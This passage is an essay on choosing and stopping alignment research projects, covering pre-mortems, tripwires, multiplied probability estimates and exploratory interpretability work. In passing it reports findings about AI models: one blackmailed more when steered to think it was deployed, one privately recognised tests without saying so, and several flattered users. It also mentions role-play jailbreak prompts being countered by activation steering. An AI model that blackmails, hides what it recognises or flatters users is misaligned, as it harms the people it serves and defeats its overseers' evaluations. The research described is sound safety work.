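> 11 January 2027. We will stop the training project if, on the model we plan to train, any of our five instructions brings flattery below 10% without raising coldness by more than 5 points. We will average four runs. A colleague from the neighbouring group will read the results on 22 January and decide.

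The tripwire uses an average because the coldness rate varied by 4 to 11 points across repeated runs of FIGS, so a single run could set it off, or fail to, by chance. The team has to set the 10% threshold before seeing the results, because a team that sees 8.2% on the last day will find good reasons why the threshold should have been 5%.

Klein is less enthusiastic than Kahneman about rules of this kind. He argues that a checklist tells people what to do if a condition holds, but in a complex situation it takes expertise to judge whether it does. That is a good reason to base a tripwire on a number or an event wherever possible. For example, "stop if no developer has named a person to run the method by 5 February" requires far less judgement than "stop if developers lose interest".

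The colleague is there because people are bad at obeying their own stopping rules. Experiments in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* gave senior executives a failing new product and found a strong tendency to carry on with it. They also tested five remedies, none of which removed the tendency completely. Better information didn't help much, and neither did having the executives commit at launch to a rule they had written themselves. The most effective remedy was bringing in somebody new to make the decision, followed closely by having the executives commit to a rule set for them in advance.

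The finding concerns executives and products, but researchers have at least as many reasons to carry on with a project, including a half-written paper and a student who needs it. It is evidence against letting the team both set the tripwire and judge whether it has been crossed, which is the most natural arrangement. The outside critics could propose the threshold instead, and someone with no stake in the project could judge the result.

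A funder could also hold this power. Public funders usually leave a project alone once they have made the grant. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes an exception at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, where staff can abandon a project or shrink or expand its budget and timeline. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, a manager there can quickly end a project that fails to progress. For an alignment project, progress would have to include the adopter's steps. Otherwise a team could meet every technical milestone and the funder would never step in, even if the adopter did nothing.

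### How multiplying can mislead

Each probability in the product has to assume that the earlier links held. If somebody asks the three researchers how likely a developer is to try their method, without stating that assumption, they might sensibly say 5%, because the method will probably fail before any developer sees it. If they then use 5% for the fourth link, they count the earlier failures twice, and the product falls from 2.25% to less than 0.4%.

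The error can also make an estimate too high. If flattery survives the best instructions the team can write, it may be hard to remove, and training may be less likely to fix it than the 60% the team would otherwise estimate. Pulipaka and colleagues write that no training-stage fix is yet established and that even carefully filtered training data can produce a sycophantic model, so 60% looks generous.

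Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Someone who has passed four unlikely stages probably has strengths that the original estimates missed, and people find it hard to adjust enough for this when they are only imagining that the stages have been passed.

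People also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make a project look hopeless by adding links. Suppose a sceptic divides "a developer tries it" into four steps: the right person hears of the method, has time for it, gets permission, and can fit it into the training schedule. Each step seems about 60% likely. Multiplied together, they give 13% for the whole link instead of 30%, and the estimated chance of impact falls from 2.25% to about 1%, although nobody has learned anything new about developers. If the product of the steps doesn't roughly match the team's estimate for the whole link, the team should work out which estimate is wrong before using either.

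*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing alternatives has the opposite effect. A team that thinks of ten other ways its work might help, gives each a 5% chance, and treats them as independent will calculate a 40% chance that at least one works. An unlisted route can be real, as the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed, but most lists of ten repeat the same hope in different words, so their items aren't independent.

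None of this makes multiplication itself a mistake. Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds of cryonics working (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example, but Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional all along. In a discussion of Kaufman's Facebook post, a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

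The comparison between the two plans is also much more reliable than either plan's estimated chance of impact. The chances that the method works, that it carries over and that the gain would not have come anyway are the same in both plans, so they cancel out in the comparison. If the 60% should have been 30%, both chances of impact halve, but the new plan is still 2.9 times as good per week.

The evidence on the last link is mixed. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flattered less than the older GPT-4o, which suggests that developers are making progress on their own. But the eight newer models in FIGS still failed in 26% to 64% of the flattery scenarios with their usual prompt. The tests differ, so the figures aren't comparable, but flattery is clearly still a problem.

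### Comparing the project with its alternatives

Whether a 3.75% chance is good enough depends on what the three researchers would do instead. Suppose they could spend ten weeks writing better instructions and persuading a developer to use them, with an invented 3% chance of making a difference. That is 0.3% per week, slightly better than the 0.25% per week for the improved training project.

The size of the benefit matters too. If training would remove twice as much flattery as an instruction, the training project is ahead again, at the equivalent of 0.5%. The same people should estimate both projects, using about the same number of links for each. Otherwise, the project they have examined more closely will look worse just because its chain is longer.

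The project itself may also produce the alternative. If the early test ends the training, the team has a working instruction that it can send to developers the same week. The calculation above doesn't count this benefit, so it probably undervalues the early test. If developers reply that they already know about the instruction and don't use it, the team also learns something about the fourth link.

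### Scoring the record afterwards

On the date in the premise, somebody should go back to the dated record and mark each cause as having happened, not happened or been impossible to judge. Causes that the team acted on and that then didn't happen need a separate mark, because they aren't false alarms. The team then lists what did go wrong and checks which items came up in the session. A cause that nobody mentioned suggests that the session included the wrong people, while one that the team dismissed points to a problem with the sorting.

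The probabilities also need a score, and a common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the instruction isn't enough and the training works, but the method doesn't carry over to frontier models. The three forecasts score 0.5² = 0.25, 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.5² = 0.25, an average of 0.22. The forecasts for the last two links were conditional on the third succeeding, so they get no score.

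That is barely better than guessing, and three forecasts are too few to show much either way. A research group would have to pool the links from perhaps twenty projects before it could learn anything about its judgement from the scores. Scoring only the final outcome would be worse, because nearly every project with a 3.75% chance of success fails, and the forecast looks excellent after each failure even if the true chance was 10%.

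Without a record, a team has to rely on memory. In December 2013, Jonah Sinick and a partner started Cognito Mentoring, a free advice service for intellectually curious students. Just under a hundred people asked them for advice, and the reviews were good. A few months later, they put the project into "maintenance mode" and explained why in *Moving on from Cognito Mentoring*. They had lowered their estimate of its social value and saw no steady source of income. They also wanted experience from other jobs, and thought they could learn more about the project's potential by letting it grow slowly in the background.

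A reader asked how many of these reasons the founders had predicted in their pre-mortem. The reply didn't give a number or mention a list. Several had been "lurking in the back of our minds", and other people had raised them, but the founders hadn't considered them decisive. Until a few weeks before the decision, they thought there was a reasonable chance they should continue.

They said the main warning sign was that they had "strained to think of ways to disseminate our content". They had hoped that ideas would come to them as they went along. They had noticed this gap in the route to impact, but apparently nothing obliged them to act on it by a particular date. The doubts may also have seemed clearer in hindsight than they had been at the time, which nobody can check without a dated record.

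They wrote down what would change their minds about stopping. They would consider reviving the project if the site steadily reached thousands of page views a day, and would leave it alone if traffic stayed at around a hundred.

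## Projects that cannot name a route in advance

The sycophancy team could estimate its chance of impact because it knew who might use its method. Some researchers can't, because they want to find out how something works and don't know what they will find, let alone who would use it. A reviewer who insists on a route to impact will turn them down, and if the most important discoveries tend to start this way, that reviewer will be rejecting the most valuable research.

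### Newton, Darwin and the ten-year plan

A comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* strongly objects to the way DeepMind's team chooses projects, with its theories of change and its aim of having an impact within about ten years. The commenter is almost certainly Richard Ngo, since they answer to Richard and mention research on coalitional agency, a theory Ngo has been developing. Ngo expects the team's approach to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and certainly not before they had thought of them.

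Ngo also worries about how the question affects researchers. He thinks that considering only plans that could work within ten years creates a sense of scarcity and tension. Even if every exploratory project were funded, researchers who kept asking themselves who would adopt their work might stop noticing odd results that no adopter had asked for.

Potts has watched several topics in AI go from obscure to central. Generating text was once a niche subject, and reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. Potts is reluctant to dismiss any area because doing so might steer people away from something that later matters, and would rather argue about one claim at a time. A facilitator can likewise ask for objections that somebody can check, such as "the testing team has no time to run this", instead of dismissals like "this kind of work never leads anywhere".

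Another criticism comes from *What just happened?*, a 2026 history of alignment research that is probably also by Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. It argues that routes are too easy to name, because the future could go in so many ways that people can nearly always find a scenario in which the work they already want to do would help.

One of its examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. The author, who joined the company in 2021, remembers a colleague presenting it as alignment work, roughly because models that can look things up will be more honest. That argument was apparently enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Anyone who had approved the project for its stated route would have missed this effect,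 which was its largest. The account is one participant's recollection, and the honesty argument may have been sincere.

If researchers often can't name a route to impact for good projects but nearly always can for bad ones, a reviewer who demands a route will tend to reject good projects and accept bad ones. History suggests favouring research that rewards deep investigation over shallower work that only seems helpful on the margin.

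### Curiosity with a question behind it

The famous cases support the objection less than they first seem to. David Bau, whose lab studies the internals of AI models, answered the DeepMind post at a workshop with the story of Galileo, and his response was published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). In 1609 Galileo built a spyglass, improved its magnification from three times to twenty, and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators saw its military potential and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where he had no practical reason to look, and found the moons of Jupiter.

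A reader objected that Bau's essay made Galileo sound idly curious, when he had long been wrestling with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would shed light on them. Bau agreed and added more background on the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Galileo could not have said who would use the discovery of Jupiter's moons, but a reviewer who asked which question he hoped to settle would have let him carry on, because he could have named that dispute.

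Potts lists four fields that people dismissed as irrelevant before a major use appeared: theoretical physics (the atomic bomb), number theory (modern encryption), information theory (digital communication) and neural networks (most of today's AI). Nobody could have foreseen the use of number theory, but information theory is a poor example of an unforeseeable use. Outsiders may have thought the subject obscure, but its founding paper was about communication, and Claude Shannon published it in 1948 while working for an obvious adopter, the American telephone company Bell.

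Research can also have terrible uses that nobody foresaw, such as the atomic bomb. Another reader of the DeepMind post pointed out that curiosity drove much of the progress in AI, and so helped to create the problem that alignment researchers are trying to solve. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field later put this aside to improve its scores. He admitted that it is easy to make a theory fit the past in this way.

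The DeepMind team accepts much of the objection. It says that the biggest insights may well come from undirected exploration and that some of the field should do it, though its own members disagree about how much to prioritise it. But the team expects researchers to do too much of it, because many of them like it best. It also felt that its months on sparse autoencoders had shown that an intellectually satisfying problem can be unimportant. The team bases its claim that there is too much curiosity-driven work on its impression of the field, and admits that this is hard to judge.

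### Two weeks, then a test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* has separate rules for exploratory projects, which don't need a theory of change or a proxy task at the start. The researchers first choose a setting, such as reasoning models or deception by models that people actually use, where they are likely to find something that matters from several points of view. They then follow their curiosity for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and accepts that slower kinds of research need longer.

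Every few days the researchers stop to ask what the big idea is and whether they are lost in a detail. When the period ends, they look for a proxy task that would test what they think they have found, ideally with someone from outside the project present. If they can't find one, they should normally move on. They may extend the period once, with a new limit.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, two researchers the team supervised, worked roughly like this. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from, and found that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. Given the word "Wait", the base model did this fairly well too. Perhaps it already had the ability but did not use it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the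 reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody could have planned this test on the first day, because it depended on noticing the sentences that begin with "Wait".

Researchers who choose a test after seeing their results can choose one they are sure to pass. The DeepMind team guards against this mainly by requiring evidence that means something outside interpretability. "This feature seems to represent the idea of being tested" is weak evidence. "When we adjust the model this way, it blackmails people more often" is stronger, because that prediction could have been wrong.

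One reader proposed an exception for researchers who can explain why a proxy task is hard to find and why the work is worth continuing without one. The reply was that this seemed reasonable but was a high bar. The exception would allow some theoretical work, because theorists can often explain both.

### "What is the Assistant?"

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey's group starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries everything it can think of until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

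The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with somebody wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed more. This result was informative because the researchers hadn't been trying to produce it. If they had set out to increase blackmail, they could have done so by damaging the model in some way that had nothing to do with recognising tests.

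Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character that a chatbot plays by default. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the finished paper, gives a precise answer. The researchers had three language models play 275 characters, recorded the average activations for each character, and looked for the main way the characters differed. In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards, to sober ones, such as evaluators and analysts. The default Assistant was close to the sober end.

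The researchers then defined a direction, the Assistant Axis, as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for the other characters. They found that models stayed near the Assistant end during coding but drifted away from it when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. To stop the drift, they set a floor:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along that axis, and τ is the floor. If the position is above the floor, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5.

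Lu and colleagues tested this on two models, using prompts that assign the model a different character to get harmful answers. The floor cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. They tried many combinations of layers and floors and reported the best one, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts. Still, a question with no adopter and no proxy task led to a safety technique that a developer could try.

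DeepMind's rules, applied strictly, might have ended this project. They allow two weeks plus an equal extension, and the researchers spent at least four weeks without a clear goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the project might not have gone anywhere if the researchers had tried to invent proxy tasks at the beginning. It justifies the exception by saying that Lindsey's team has unusually good taste in research problems and early access to models nobody else has examined, and adds that many readers have neither advantage.

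Access to the models can't explain this success, because all three were openly available and anyone could have done the same work. That leaves taste and luck, which are hard to tell apart until a researcher has a long record. Lindsey's team has since moved towards work that should matter within 18 months, though Lindsey says it still does basic science.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The training rewarded only accurate rebuilding, which is close to the measure that misled researchers working on sparse autoencoders. But they also used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it exposed cases in which the model believed it was being tested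 and didn't mention it. AI agents equipped with the method also beat the alternatives on a benchmark that involves investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These final checks are much better evidence of the method's usefulness than the rebuilding score.

Some researchers would rather measure understanding itself. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which an OpenAI researcher published four days after the DeepMind post, calls open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs" but also calls good feedback essential. One possible test is to replace a model's activations with the values an explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers must use weaker ones for now. One reader replied that full human understanding of a model is probably impossible because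 models contain too much detail. Even a researcher who gives up on full understanding could use such a test to learn whether a two-week exploration had explained anything.

### What would settle the argument

Newton, Darwin and Galileo are famous because they succeeded. Suppose that 1,000 research projects produced ten breakthroughs, and that nobody could have named a route for nine of the ten. That sounds like strong support for Ngo, but it depends on how many of the other projects had no route either:

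| Projects with no route, out of 1,000 | Breakthrough rate without a route | Breakthrough rate with a route |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9 in 900, or 1% | 1 in 100, or 1% |
| 300 | 9 in 300, or 3% | 1 in 700, or 0.14% |

In the first case, having a route makes no difference. In the second, projects without one are 21 times as likely to produce a breakthrough. We can't tell from history which case is closer to the truth, because we know which projects succeeded but not how many there were.

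The evidence for time limits also suffers from selection bias. A project that stops after two weeks leaves no record of what a third week would have shown. The DeepMind team illustrates its rules mostly with projects that worked, and calls its accounts of three of those projects stylised.

A fair comparison would start with a complete list of projects, record at the outset which ones could name a route, and follow them all for years. The medical study of 101 promising discoveries came close, but it included only papers that had claimed a practical use. It therefore shows how often claimed uses failed to develop, but not how often research that claimed no use turned out to have one.

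Breakthroughs are also rare enough to make any such study difficult. Suppose one exploratory project in 200 produces a result worth 100 ordinary ones, and the rest produce nothing. Suppose also that one focused project in four produces an ordinary result. The average exploratory project is then worth twice as much as the average focused one (0.5 against 0.25). But a funder who backed 100 exploratory projects would have a 61% chance of seeing no breakthrough (0.995¹⁰⁰), and might well conclude that exploration was a waste of money. The funder would need to back about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

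A research organisation could more easily find out whether its time limits are too short. Of the explorations that reach their limit without a proxy task, it could let a random one in five continue for two more months. If these almost never find anything, the organisation loses little by enforcing the limit. If several of them end up like the Assistant project, the limit is too strict. The results would not apply to the next Newton, but within a few years they would help the organisation decide about ordinary exploratory work.

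### A premise for exploratory work

A team with no route can still run a version of the pre-mortem. Suppose two researchers want to know what a language model works out about the person it is talking to, and what it does with this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that activations can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context hints at it, so there is something to look at. The researchers have no adopter in mind and give themselves two weeks. Before they start, somebody reads this out:

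> It is 12 March 2027 and our two weeks are over. We ran the experiments we wanted and wrote up what we saw. Nobody, including us, has acted differently as a result. Our next project is the one we would have chosen anyway. Each of us will now write down, alone, why this happened.

The premise includes the team because the first people to use an exploratory finding are usually the ones who made it. This also makes it harder to blame outsiders. The two researchers might name failures they can prevent, such as "We found forty patterns and never checked whether any of them affected the model's answers" or "We spent the second week improving our plotting tool."

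The researchers then write down a few findings that would have been worth having, and what they would have done the next day with each. For example, if the model gave worse medical advice to people it took for teenagers, they would tell the developer. If it guessed which users were safety testers, they would change how they test it. If someone lists "a complete map of what the model knows about users" but can't say what they would do with it, the team should ask which question the map would answer. It is enough to name an unsettled dispute that the map would help resolve, as Galileo could have done for his own work.

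The listed findings are only examples, and the project does not have to produce them. An unexpected finding counts just as much if it changes what the researchers do next. The Assistant team, for instance, could hardly have listed its own result in advance.

| | Project with a route | Exploratory project |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined failure | The method worked and the adopter did nothing | The exploration ended and nobody acted differently, including the team |
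| Written down first | The links and the adopter | The question, the time limit and a few findings worth having |
| Imagined date | After the adopter has faced the decision several times | The end of the time limit |
| What comes next | The team acts on the causes and watches its tripwires | The team finds a test, takes one extension or stops |

On 12 March, a colleague from outside the project reads the page and asks what the two researchers now believe that they didn't believe before, and what prediction would test it. If they have a good answer and want to build on it, they can write down a route to impact, as an ordinary project would, and run the usual pre-mortem before spending six months on the work.

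### When every project has to name a route

Using the exercise too often would harm junior researchers first. A pre-mortem lowers people's confidence. An experienced researcher can weigh this against past projects that worked out, but a student with a first idea has no such record and may drop the idea. The DeepMind team also makes an exception for people with proven taste, so the strictest rules apply to those who have had the least chance to develop taste. Nobody has measured how many ideas are lost this way.

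*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends a gentler approach for people early in their careers, which is to choose a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days, and change it if something better turns up. The team did this when it searched records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, first for strange behaviour and then for signs that the model recognised tests. It found some of both, and in one record the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading." The team says it got much less done before it had a goal. A supervisor can suggest a tentative goal in the first week and save the pre-mortem for ideas that survive that week.

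The exercise also favours adopters who exist today, because a research team can't ask whoever tests AI models in 2035 what they will need. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should want knowledge that outlasts those models. If a group applies the no-effect premise to every project, those with a named user next year will tend to win, and the group could give up long-term work without deciding to. It can avoid this by reserving a share of its time in advance, perhaps a fifth, for projects that face only the exploratory version of the exercise.

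If funding depends on having a route, people without one will make one up. A reviewer can reduce the temptation by accepting "we don't know yet" from applicants who ask for a small sum for a fixed period. *What just happened?* recommends that people state the beliefs behind their more complicated decisions and admit when those beliefs turn out to be false. For WebGPT, one such belief might have been that browsing would improve honesty more than it sped up the race to build commercial chatbots. A funder could ask for these beliefs in the first application and review them when the same people reapply.
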